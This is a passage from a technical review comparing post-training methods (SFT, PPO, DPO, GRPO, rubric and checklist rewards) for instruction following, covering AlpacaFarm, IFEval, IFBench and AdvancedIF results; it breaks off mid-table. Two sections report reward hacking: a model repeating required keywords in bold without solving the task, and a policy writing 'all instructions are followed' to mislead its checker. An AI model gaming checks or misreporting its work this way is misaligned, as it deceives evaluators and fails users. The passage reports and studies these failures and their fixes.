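Fine-tuning on demonstrations (SFT) raised the win rate by 38 points, and PPO added another 11. More demonstrations would probably not have matched PPO's gain, since the model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples did slightly worse than the one fine-tuned on 10,000. The 52,000 examples include the instructions used in PPO training, so exposure to more instructions doesn't explain PPO's lead either. That lead is 0.43 on the Bradley–Terry scale, which corresponds to winning about 61% of direct comparisons with the SFT model.

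Without any reinforcement learning, best-of-1024 sampling gained more than half as much as PPO, so the reward model had clearly learned something useful. But expert iteration, which fine-tunes the SFT model to imitate answers chosen by best-of-N sampling, gained only 1.4 points, less than the margin of error. Further SFT on the answers crowdworkers preferred made the model worse. On this data, PPO was the only training method that clearly improved on SFT in the human evaluation.

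The answers also became much longer, averaging 278 characters for the SFT model, 570 for best-of-16 sampling and 637 for PPO. (The paper gives the last figure in tokens, but the models could write at most 300 tokens, so the unit is presumably characters.) Crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers, and the win rates in the table are not corrected for length. In OpenAI's summarization study, length explained about a third of the RLHF model's lead over SFT, and it could easily explain as much here.

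Dubois and colleagues then replaced the crowdworkers' training labels with labels from language models, while crowdworkers still judged the results. PPO trained on GPT-4's labels reached a win rate of 50%, five points below PPO trained on human labels but six above SFT. Another version used 13 simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of their labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. It reached only 43%, about the same as SFT. With the same algorithm and starting model, changing the source of the labels changed the win rate by as much as 12 points.

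GPT-4's labels agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, almost as often as another crowdworker's did (66%). But the results were misleading when GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the outputs. Its ratings kept rising as optimization continued, and it rated best-of-1024 far above PPO. When humans did both, win rates rose and then fell, and PPO came out ahead.

### Performance on unfamiliar instructions

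*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) examined whether PPO's advantage holds when instructions differ from those in training, which the AlpacaFarm test does not show. It compared SFT, PPO and best-of-16 sampling, using the SFT, PPO and reward models that Dubois and colleagues had released. The models and human training labels were the same as before, and only the tests were new. GPT-4, rather than human judges, compared each answer with one from Davinci003.

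They used three sets of instructions:

- **Familiar instructions.** The researchers generated new ones in the same way as the training set.
- **AlpacaEval.** This is the AlpacaFarm test set, which combines instructions from several public collections.
- **Sequential Instructions.** Each of these has several connected steps. One asks the model to sort sadness, joy, anger, fear and disgust into two categories and explain why each emotion fits its category.

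PPO had the highest win rate on all three sets, followed by best-of-16 and then SFT. The paper shows the win rates only in a bar chart, without exact figures. It also compares generalization gaps, meaning the win rate on familiar instructions minus the win rate on unfamiliar ones. The three methods had similar gaps on AlpacaEval, but PPO's gap was much smaller than the others' on the multi-step instructions.

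When Kirk and colleagues compared PPO and best-of-16 directly with SFT, the win rate of each was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions. This difference was not visible in the generalization gaps. It suggests that preference training helps more with unusual requests, which real users often make.

The result on multi-step instructions is harder to interpret because the PPO model's answers were more than twice as long as the SFT model's. The SFT model's shorter answers may have skipped steps, in which case PPO's advantage is real. GPT-4 may also have favoured the longer answers regardless of whether they completed every step. Counting completed steps would separate these explanations.

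There is also some reason to doubt GPT-4 as a judge. Kirk and colleagues compared its judgments of summaries with people's, using 25 inputs from each test set. For news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time. People preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time. GPT-4 thus found a clear difference between the models where people found none, although the sample is tiny and GPT-4 agreed with individual human choices on more than 70% of these summaries. For instructions, Kirk and colleagues relied on other researchers' earlier validation of the judge.

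"Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity" also covers summarization, with LLaMA 7B models trained on Reddit posts using OpenAI's human comparisons and then tested on news articles. Best-of-16 beat PPO and PPO beat SFT on both kinds of text, but the gap between Reddit and news performance was about the same for all three methods. PPO's smaller generalization gap on multi-step instructions therefore doesn't hold for RLHF in general.

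### PPO against DPO on the same data

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares the two algorithms using the same starting models and preference data, with at most 60,908 comparisons per dataset. The datasets include human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. PPO did better on average with every dataset, but the differences were small and some individual results favored DPO.

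| What the tests measured | Average change from DPO to PPO (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, with a model as judge | +3.4 |

Overall instruction following stayed about the same, although PPO did better on AlpacaEval 2. In AlpacaFarm's version with simulated labels and judges, DPO and PPO tied at 46.8%. The choice of algorithm therefore seems to matter less than the preference data. Results in AlpacaFarm varied by 12 points across label sources, more than any difference in the table, but the two projects used different measures.

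The choice of algorithm can matter more when the data suit DPO poorly. With preferences from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, PPO improved on the SFT model but DPO did not, possibly because PPO's reward model can score the policy's own answers even when they are quite different from those in the dataset.

### Is instruction following already in the pretrained model?

Some researchers think alignment is largely superficial, in that pretraining supplies the knowledge and skills and fine-tuning mainly teaches the model to present them as an assistant would. The best-known evidence is LIMA, a 2023 model. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), says that LIMA's developers fine-tuned it on only 1,000 varied, high-quality examples and reported alignment comparable to that of much larger models.

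The effect of prompting supports the same view, because a prompt changes a model's behaviour without changing its parameters. Giving GPT-3 a few-shot prompt cut InstructGPT's win rate against it from 85% to 71%, which closed almost half the gap between the two models on the Bradley–Terry scale. AlpacaFarm's results are also consistent with this view. Training on 10,000 demonstrations closed most of the gap between LLaMA 7B and Davinci003, and using five times as many brought no further improvement. If the model had been learning new skills from the demonstrations, the extra ones should have helped.

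In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested Olmo 3 on school mathematics problems. Olmo 3 is a family of open 7B models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The pretrained version solved 56% of the problems with one attempt at each, and about 95% at least once in 16 attempts. The fully trained reasoning version solved 93% on a single attempt. The model could therefore already solve most of the problems before fine-tuning, but not reliably.

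The later training still matters despite this finding, because someone who asks a question once needs a reliable answer. Demonstrations alone don't seem to provide all the reliability that training can add. In AlpacaFarm, PPO gained 11 points after additional demonstrations had stopped helping. This is compatible with a weaker version of the superficial view, in which PPO also draws on existing abilities but selects among them better than imitation does. That is plausible because PPO learns from answers the policy generates, but the experiment cannot distinguish better selection from new learning.

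AlpacaFarm's SFT model is also a poor test of what demonstrations can do without RLHF. Kirk and colleagues note that the model's example answers came from Davinci003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO. The SFT model could pick up some of the effects of RLHF by imitating those answers. The same problem affects any SFT dataset that contains answers from assistants trained with RLHF.

Olmo 3 followed instructions less well when its training skipped demonstrations altogether. Its developers also applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. Karouzos and colleagues found that the resulting versions met 49% of the requirements on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions, compared with 79% for the reasoning model that had gone through SFT and DPO first. The training data overlapped with some IFEval prompts, so the exact scores should be read with some caution.

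### When SFT generalizes as well as reinforcement learning

Researchers studying reasoning models have a slogan, "RL generalizes, SFT memorizes". Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argued in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons had given SFT too little data. They trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 other kinds of task, including science questions and planning. GRPO, with a verifiable reward for correct answers, raised the model's average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8.

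In Hou and colleagues' experiments, GRPO sampled eight attempts per problem, whereas the usual SFT comparison uses one correct solution. Trained on about 15,000 solutions written by Qwen3-14B, a larger model, SFT roughly matched GRPO in mathematics but did worse on the other tasks. With 39,000 correct solutions, as many as GRPO had produced, SFT came close to GRPO on the other tasks too. It caught up when the researchers added about 98,000 incorrect attempts, which made the total number of attempts equal. They suggest that wrong solutions can help because many of their intermediate steps are right.

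A fresh copy of the model trained with SFT on the best mixture of data did better than GRPO, but 90% of that mixture consisted of solutions from the GRPO-trained model. SFT can therefore transfer the benefits of reinforcement learning, and sometimes improve on them, but the result does not show that developers could have skipped the reinforcement learning. It also concerns mathematical rewards rather than human preferences.

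Formatting problems may also explain some of the weak generalization in the smaller SFT experiments. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten choices per question, the model trained with GRPO scored 45.7%, while the SFT model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%, far below chance. This is probably because the SFT model rarely gave its answer in the form the test required. If so, it had become worse at following simple format instructions, and its score is weak evidence about its reasoning.

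*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SFT also affects how much a model gains from later reinforcement learning. The researchers trained models on logic puzzles with many variants of the SFT loss, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each model. For Qwen3-1.7B, the variant that scored best before reinforcement learning scored worst after it.

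Their explanation is that demonstrations written by another model often continue in ways the trained model never would. SFT spends effort on these continuations, but the model seldom produces them when it practises on its own answers. The researchers' method, PEAR, therefore gives less weight to tokens that lead to such continuations. In its simplest token-level form, the weight on token $t$ is

$$w_t = \prod_{j>t} \frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})},$$

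where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the model that wrote the demonstration. Suppose only two tokens remain after token $t$. The writer gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the model in training gives them 0.3 and 0.4. The weight is then $0.12/0.72 = 0.17$, so token $t$ counts for about a sixth of its usual loss. The full method also limits how extreme the weights can become.

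Zhang and colleagues tested PEAR on instruction following with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. The model scored 37% on IFEval after ordinary SFT and GRPO, and 58% after PEAR and the same GRPO training. On IFBench, a similar test, the scores were 17% and 30%. Part of the gap may have existed before GRPO, since the researchers report no scores from that stage. They also leave tests with learned reward models for future work. Still, if a change to SFT can move the final IFEval score by about 20 points, an experiment that uses only one SFT recipe cannot settle how much reinforcement learning adds in general.

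The source of the feedback limits what these studies can say about RLHF:

| Study | Feedback used in training | How the researchers judged the results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dubois and colleagues | Human labels, with AI labels in separate runs | Crowdworkers and language models |
| Kirk and colleagues | Human labels | GPT-4 |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | Several preference datasets, including human votes | Benchmarks, some with a model as judge |
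| Karouzos and colleagues | AI-generated preference pairs and verifiable rewards | Benchmarks and a model judge |
| Hou and colleagues | Verifiable rewards | Benchmarks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Verifiable rewards | Program checks |

Both studies of human feedback on open-ended instructions depend on the same 10,000 comparisons, 16 crowdworkers and 7B model, because Kirk and colleagues reused AlpacaFarm's models. The 2026 studies control data and computation more carefully, but none trained models on human preferences.

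### Loss of diversity

Preference training can make a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. Kirk and colleagues measured this by sampling 16 summaries of each Reddit post and converting each summary into a vector that represents its meaning. Their diversity score is one minus the average similarity between vectors, so identical summaries score zero. For Meta's OPT 6.7B, the score was 0.45 after SFT and 0.06 after RLHF. The LLaMA models showed the same pattern. Across summaries of different posts, OPT 6.7B scored 0.73 after either kind of training, so RLHF reduced the variety among its summaries of the same post but not among its summaries of different posts.

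The researchers found no meaningful drop in diversity in the instruction-following models. They suspect that their measures suit short texts better than long ones, and that differences in length distorted the comparison. Their widely cited diversity result therefore applies to summaries, and the experiment does not establish how PPO affects the variety of answers to general requests.

The RLHF objective helps explain why diversity might fall. The optimal policy multiplies the SFT model's odds of one answer over another by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward. Suppose 55% of labelers prefer answer A to answer B. A well-fitted reward model then scores A higher by $\ln(55/45) = 0.20$. If the SFT model writes A and B equally often and $\beta = 0.05$, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the odds become about 55 to 1, so the optimal policy writes A 98% of the time. SFT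 on demonstrations with a 55–45 split would tend to preserve the split.

Kirk and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ up to 1 on summarization and found that a stronger KL penalty made the summaries worse and less varied. By the reasoning above, it should have preserved more variety. The formula describes an optimum that real training may not reach, so it is at best a partial explanation.

SFT can also cause most of the loss in diversity. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on 15 tasks after every stage of Olmo 3's training. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, and the Instruct version learned from a broader mix of sources. The RL-Zero versions were trained with reinforcement learning alone. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

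| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The demonstrations probably explain much of the difference between this result and Kirk's. Many Reddit users wrote the summaries used to train Kirk's SFT models, which left plenty of variety for RLHF to remove. Two models wrote Think's demonstrations, so SFT had already removed most of the variety before DPO began. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, so its small effect on diversity is weak evidence about PPO with a reward model fitted to human choices.

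Losing diversity is harmless if the model has only stopped making mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the drop remained, so the lost variety had consisted mostly of errors. On IFEval, 83% remained, which means the trained models had become more uniform even among answers that met the instructions.

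Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that the useful quantity is the number of different good answers a model produces. They asked models to write 32 programs for each open-ended programming prompt. A program counted only if it ran without errors, and two programs counted as different only if they produced different outputs. For example, if an SFT model wrote 10 working programs, 9 of them different, and a preference-trained model wrote 24, 15 of them different, the second model would repeat itself more but give the user more to choose from.

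Shypula and colleagues found that models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning produced more duplicates among their working programs than SFT models did, but also more distinct working programs in total. They found a similar result for creative writing, but the evidence is weaker because a language model judged both quality and similarity. Preference training may help on balance for someone who wants several usable drafts. It is less helpful for someone who wants the unusual answers that a reward model scores slightly lower.

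### Loss of steerability

A model with a narrow default can still be useful if it changes its answer on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training preserves this ability, which they call steerability. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. They trained models to favour one side, then instructed them to answer from the other.

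SFT, DPO and RLHF all made the models worse at following this instruction. The loss grew with more training and, for DPO and RLHF, with a weaker KL penalty. It also appeared on topics excluded from training. The models stayed steerable for longer when they wrote free-form answers instead of choosing between two options, but their steerability declined there too. Each method caused the loss when its training signal favoured only one side, so no single stage was responsible in this experiment.

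In most cases, the models had lost the ability to tell which answer matched the requested view; less often, they could identify it but did not choose it. Dierking and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 models to match answers to views, without asking them to adopt any view. Steerability rose from near zero to over 90% after a few updates, and the models mostly kept their trained defaults. Because the matching questions resembled the steering instructions, some of the recovery may have come from practice with similar wording.

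The researchers deliberately made the training signal one-sided. They assigned the preferences themselves instead of collecting them from raters, and most runs contained no disagreement. Commercial assistants learn from many kinds of data at once, so the size of the effect does not carry over to them. But the experiment shows that a model can score better on the preferences it was trained on while getting worse at following explicit instructions, and that a test of its default answers would miss this loss.

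## Tests with constraints that a program can check

Tests with constraints that a program can check measure exact instruction following separately from the other qualities that raise win rates. Training on general preferences improves scores on these tests only a little. Reinforcement learning with program checks improves them far more, but it can make the rest of the answer worse.

### IFEval and IFBench

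IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, such as word limits, forbidden words, a set number of bullet points and a ban on commas. Zhou and colleagues chose constraints that were easy to check or common in practice. They added one to three constraints to each task, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then checked every prompt by hand.

Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts whose answer meets every constraint, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints met. The strict score uses only the answer as written. The loose score also uses seven edited versions, made by removing the bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and counts a constraint as met if any of the eight versions passes. In 2023, GPT-4's prompt-level scores were 76.9% strict and 79.3% loose.

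In one prompt, the user asks for a funny name for a new time zone and tells the model to repeat the request word for word first, with nothing before it. The sample answer opens with the request, so it passes the strict check. It then suggests "Timey-Wimey 5:28" and four more names. The user wanted only one, but the program does not check that. If the answer had started with a separate line reading "Sure, here it is:", it would fail the strict check but pass the loose one, because deleting the first line leaves the request at the top. The prompt forbids such an opening, so the loose score is too lenient for some instructions.

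By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, argued that most models had overfitted to its 25 types of constraint, since developers often build training data from the same list. They therefore created IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint. Some of these constraints came from language model users, and others test skills such as counting and copying. One requires twice as many statements as questions, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. They added most of the constraints to real user requests that the public had not seen, and people checked that each constraint suited its request.

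The same researchers wrote 29 further constraints for training, called IFTrain, which overlap slightly with the test constraints. Both sets include constraints requiring a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence, in almost the same words, and constraints requiring palindromes. A model trained on IFTrain therefore gets a little practice for the test.

### What each training stage added

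Pyatkin and colleagues tested several versions of Tülu 3 8B, the openly documented model described earlier. The last column shows scores on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a model to judge general answer quality and corrects for answer length.

| Version | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| SFT and DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Finished Tülu 3 (SFT, DPO and a short run with verifiable rewards) | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
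| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

(The paper's introduction gives the last IFBench score as 45.9, but its tables give 44.6.)

DPO nearly tripled the AlpacaEval score but added only 8 points on IFEval and 5 on IFBench. Reinforcement learning on constraints added 11 points on IFEval and 19 on IFBench but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12 points.

The DPO gain did not come from human preferences either. In *Tulu 3*, GPT-4o rated four answers to each prompt for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The researchers used the answer with the highest average rating as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) puts the cost of this labelling at about $10,000.

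About 20,000 of the pairs did not need ratings. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints, and an answer to the relaxed prompt became the rejected answer to the original. About 35% of the 271,000 pairs targeted constraints, and about 66,000 used constraint types from IFEval's list. Part of the 8-point gain on IFEval therefore probably comes from training on the constraint types it tests.

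The final Tülu 3 model was also trained with program checks, on about 15,000 constraint prompts, but gained only 1.3 points on IFEval. Some trial runs reached 84.8% but tended to do worse on other tests. Pyatkin and colleagues used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts in most experiments, often with several constraints each. They trained their model with GRPO and rewarded it for each constraint it met. On IFBench, accuracy rose most for rules about individual words (such as using only words with a prime number of letters), from 7% to 48%. For counting constraints, it rose only from 45% to 53%.

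### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

Pyatkin and colleagues also compared DPO with GRPO, using the same prompts and the same checking programs. For DPO, they collected answers from five other models and paired an answer that met every constraint with an answer that broke at least one. With GRPO, the model learned from its own answers.

| Starting model | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
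| SFT | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| SFT | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| SFT and DPO | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| SFT and DPO | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO led by 9 to 10 points on IFEval but by only 1 to 3 on IFBench, where 1.3 points is four prompts. Starting from the same model, the researchers' final GRPO recipe scored 44.6 on IFBench, 14 points more than the GRPO run in this comparison. So on unfamiliar constraints, the details of the training recipe seem to matter more than the choice between these two algorithms.

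The DPO data also had few good examples for hard prompts. The five models met every constraint on only 6% to 26% of the prompts, and mostly succeeded on the same easy ones. Of the fully correct answers, 54% were to prompts with a single constraint and only 2% were to prompts with five. GRPO, by contrast, could learn from any prompt on which the model's own attempts differed in score.

Carefully built pairs can make DPO much more effective. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) changed one constraint in each prompt and collected answers that satisfied the old version, the new version or both. For example, if the limit changes from 100 words to 200, an answer of 150 words satisfies only the new version. Programs checked each constraint separately.

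Training with DPO on 12,000 such pairs, built from IFEval prompts, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 71.2% to 90.7% on 108 held-out IFEval prompts. Its gain on IFBench was smaller, from 26.5% to 32.0%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved more on IFBench, from 22.5% to 36.4%, than on IFEval, from 80.6% to 88.0%. The loss function was the usual one, but a program decided which answer in each pair was better, so these results suggest that much of DPO's weakness on constraints comes from its labels.

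### More constraint types and wider ranges

IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two, but Pyatkin and colleagues got better results on both benchmarks when they trained on prompts with up to five or six. They also trained on the 29 IFTrain constraint types plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's types. The IFEval score was highest when they included all 25. The IFBench score depended much less on how many IFEval types they included, though a larger and more varied set still helped.

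The range of numbers used in training constraints also affects results. In one experiment, training prompts set limits of 20 to 40 sentences, while test prompts set limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on separate ranges like these consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked as well as training on the test range alone, and often better. Part of what a model learns from a narrow range seems to be specific to those lengths rather than a general ability to count.

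Leaving a whole category of constraints out of training lowered the IFEval score most when the category was length or keywords. Leaving out formatting or letter case made almost no difference, perhaps because the starting model already met 94% of the formatting constraints and 83% of the letter-case constraints.

### Answers that ignore the task

A wrong answer can pass program checks, as the ice-rink prompt showed, and training a model to pass them can produce answers that do not attempt the task. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and sells 25 more a day for each yuan it cuts from the price. The user asks which price cut gives the highest daily profit. The prompt also requires at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times, and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical"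 and "shoulder".

With a reduction of $x$ yuan, the profit is $(40-x)(20+25x)$, which peaks at 10,404 yuan when $x = 19.6$. The trained model repeated the required words in bold over and over, without working out any of this. Such an answer meets the keyword and highlighting constraints almost immediately, and it meets the length constraint if it is long enough.

The fall in the AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 21.3 suggests that the damage went beyond a few odd answers. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts without showing it the constraints, and the ratings fell after training. That result is weaker evidence, because some constraints make any answer look bad to a judge that can't see them. For example, even a good summary reads strangely if each word has to start with the next letter of the alphabet. AlpacaEval's prompts contain no such added constraints,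 so they can't explain the drop there.

A model can learn to meet constraints without becoming a useful assistant. In an extreme case, the researchers applied constraint training directly to the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, without demonstrations or preference data. The resulting model scored 87.8 on IFEval and 53.7 on IFBench, but 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3 on a set of school mathematics problems.

To reduce the damage, Pyatkin and colleagues combined the program checks with a general reward model. Let $V$ be the reward from the checks and $S$ the reward model's score. The final reward is

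$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7,\\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7,\\ V & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

They chose 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score. Suppose meeting a constraint earns 1 point. A good answer that meets it then gets 2, a poor one gets 0.5, and any answer that breaks it gets 0. The combined reward therefore encourages better answers among those that pass, but it still ranks keyword spam that passes above an excellent answer that fails.

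The model trained this way scored 86.1 on IFEval, 30 on IFBench and 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2. It recovered most of the answer quality lost by training on the checks alone, but kept a little under half of that training's gain on IFEval and only about a quarter of its gain on IFBench. The researchers call the loss on instruction following slight, but a fall from 44.6 to 30 on IFBench does not seem slight. Shorter training may explain some of the loss, since they reported the combined model after 1,100 steps and most of their runs lasted about 2,000. The reward model came from the Tülu 3 project, so its scoring was also based on AI feedback.

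### Adding a model judge to the program checks

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) included constraints that no program can check. It divided constraints into hard ones (length, format and keywords) and soft ones, which require understanding the text. Programs checked the hard constraints, and QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, judged the soft ones. An answer got one point for meeting all the hard constraints and one for meeting all the soft ones, and the reward was the average of the two scores.

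The training set had 22,000 prompts with an average of 6.2 constraints each. The researchers started from existing answers and had a model write constraints that each answer already met, to avoid impossible combinations. Training the Tülu 3 SFT model on these prompts with GRPO raised its strict IFEval score from 68.4% to 84.5%, compared with 79.7% for the finished Tülu 3. The model also improved on multi-turn tests and tests in other languages, although the training prompts were all single-turn and in English.

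Peng and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the verification:

| Verification during training | IFEval | Multi-IF (third turn) | CFBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programs for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft ones | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| QwQ-32B for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Programs for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
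| Programs, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for soft constraints | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |

Training with program checks alone gave the worst results on all three tests, even on IFEval, which is scored by programs. One likely reason is that 78% of the constraints in the training set were soft, so most of them went unchecked. Replacing QwQ-32B as the judge with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is larger but does not reason at length, lowered the IFEval score by almost eight points. Training with a 7B judge that had learned to imitate QwQ-32B gave a score of 80.0, and this judge needed one GPU instead of eight.

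The AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0 during Peng and colleagues' training but fell in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment. Rewarding the model for meeting soft constraints, such as those on style and content, may have helped. But Peng and colleagues also started with an SFT model that scored poorly, while Pyatkin and colleagues started with one already trained with DPO, and both ended at about 22. The finished Tülu 3 scored 39.9 in Peng and colleagues' evaluation. Their results therefore do not show that adding a judge would preserve the gains from earlier preference training.

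### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric or checklist extends this approach by giving each prompt its own list of yes-or-no questions. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a rubric for a conversation about hikes in the Ozarks, with questions about whether the answer lists five to eight hikes, orders them by duration and replaces two trails from the previous turn. The paper's benchmark, also called AdvancedIF, has 1,645 conversations with rubrics written by people.

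Writing rubrics by hand for a large training set would have been too expensive, so the researchers, most of them at Meta, trained one model to write them and another to check answers against them. The checker learned from people's verdicts on individual criteria. Its agreement with people rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Reinforcement learning with these rubrics raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 51.4% to 58.1% on AdvancedIF and from 37.4% to 40.3% on MultiChallenge, another test with long conversations. Its IFEval score stayed at about 90%.

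Early in the experiments, the policy learned to include claims such as "all instructions are followed" in its answers, which misled the checker. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric, asking whether the answer was free of such claims and whether it was complete. They report that this solved the problem.

They also tested whether to reward partial success. Rewarding the model only when it met every criterion gave a score of 58.1, while a reward equal to the share of criteria met gave 53.6. For a mixture of the two, the paper reports an average of 55.7, but the three category scores beside it average 52.8; both figures are below the score for the all-or-nothing reward.

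That result may not hold for longer rubrics. If a model meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently, it will meet all of them 70% of the time with 7 criteria but only 36% with 20. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) used 10 to 40 criteria per prompt and gave partial credit, so an answer meeting 28 of 30 criteria would earn more than one meeting 15. After training on 1,000 prompts, a 4B model met 15.5 percentage points more of the criteria on held-out prompts and gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge.

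Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which supplies training data. They describe AdvancedIF as independently developed, but He and colleagues state that Surge supplied the benchmark's prompts and rubrics. Similar writing guidelines could therefore explain some of the gain on AdvancedIF.

The paper also shows that writing a good criterion takes a lot of work. When a rubric required a poet to avoid alliteration, the judge objected to the phrase "his heart", so the rubric's author had to define alliteration more precisely. Before using a criterion, rubric authors compared the judge's verdict on an answer with their own. They then edited the answer so that the correct verdict changed, and checked that the judge's verdict changed too.

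Models can also write the checklists. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), researchers had four small models answer each of 130,000 user requests. From these answers, a 72B model listed the ways an answer could fail. It then scored new answers on each item, with help from programs where possible, and the researchers used the results to choose pairs for DPO. On FollowBench, a test with progressively more constraints, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met every constraint on 75.3% of prompts after this training, up from 71.4%. The share was 73.8% without the programs, 73.6% without the 72B model's scores, and 72.8% when it wrote checklists from the requests alone.

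Two proposals from 2026 refine the scoring. *Think-with-Rubrics* uses a specially trained checker and weights hard rules and general principles separately. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* covers tasks with images and assigns each criterion to either a program or a model judge. The program may check a value taken from the answer, such as text read from an image or an object's coordinates, but not another model's verdict that the answer is correct, because it would then only repeat that model's mistakes.

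### Whether longer reasoning helps

He et al. tested four leading models of 2025 on AdvancedIF with normal and minimal reasoning. Normal reasoning raised the average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 60.9% to 68.4%, Claude 4 Sonnet from 58.2% to 63.8%, and GPT-5 from 75.5% to 77.9%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the difference was only 0.2 points. With normal reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse on instructions carried over from earlier turns, and GPT-5 did slightly worse on the developer's standing instructions in the system prompt.

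Pyatkin and colleagues found something similar in training. After constraint training, three pretrained models that learned to reason before answering scored 47 to 54 on IFBench, while versions that already had instruction training scored 45 to 46. However, the two groups also differed in other ways, including their starting point and the permitted length of their answers.

Peng and colleagues, by contrast, found that a reasoning model did worse than a much smaller model that does not reason at length. In the first turn of Multi-IF, a multilingual test, QwQ-32B met 64% of the requirements, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met 75%. These models had different training, so reasoning may not be the cause. The direct comparisons with reasoning turned up and down are better evidence, and they show a benefit that ranges from large to almost nothing.

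### Scores of leading models

When IFBench appeared in 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so these scores don't show how well current models perform.

Mehta and colleagues report more recent results on their benchmark, ComplexConstraints, which has 75 prompts with about 21 criteria each. On June 3, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led, meeting every criterion on 40.4% of the prompts, followed by GPT-5.5 with 38.7%. The gap is little more than one prompt, and Google and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. If failures were independent, even a model that met about 96% of the individual criteria would meet all of them on only about 40% of the prompts. Still, someone who needed a schedule that respects every constraint would have had to correct most of these answers.

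### What preferences teach well and what they teach weakly

The checklist study also tested two widely used reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, which predict preferences between whole answers. The researchers used each to choose preferred and rejected answers, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with DPO. InFoBench, in the fourth column, has more open-ended requirements than IFEval, and a model judges the answers.

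| Source of the labels | IFEval (strict) | FollowBench | InFoBench | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) |
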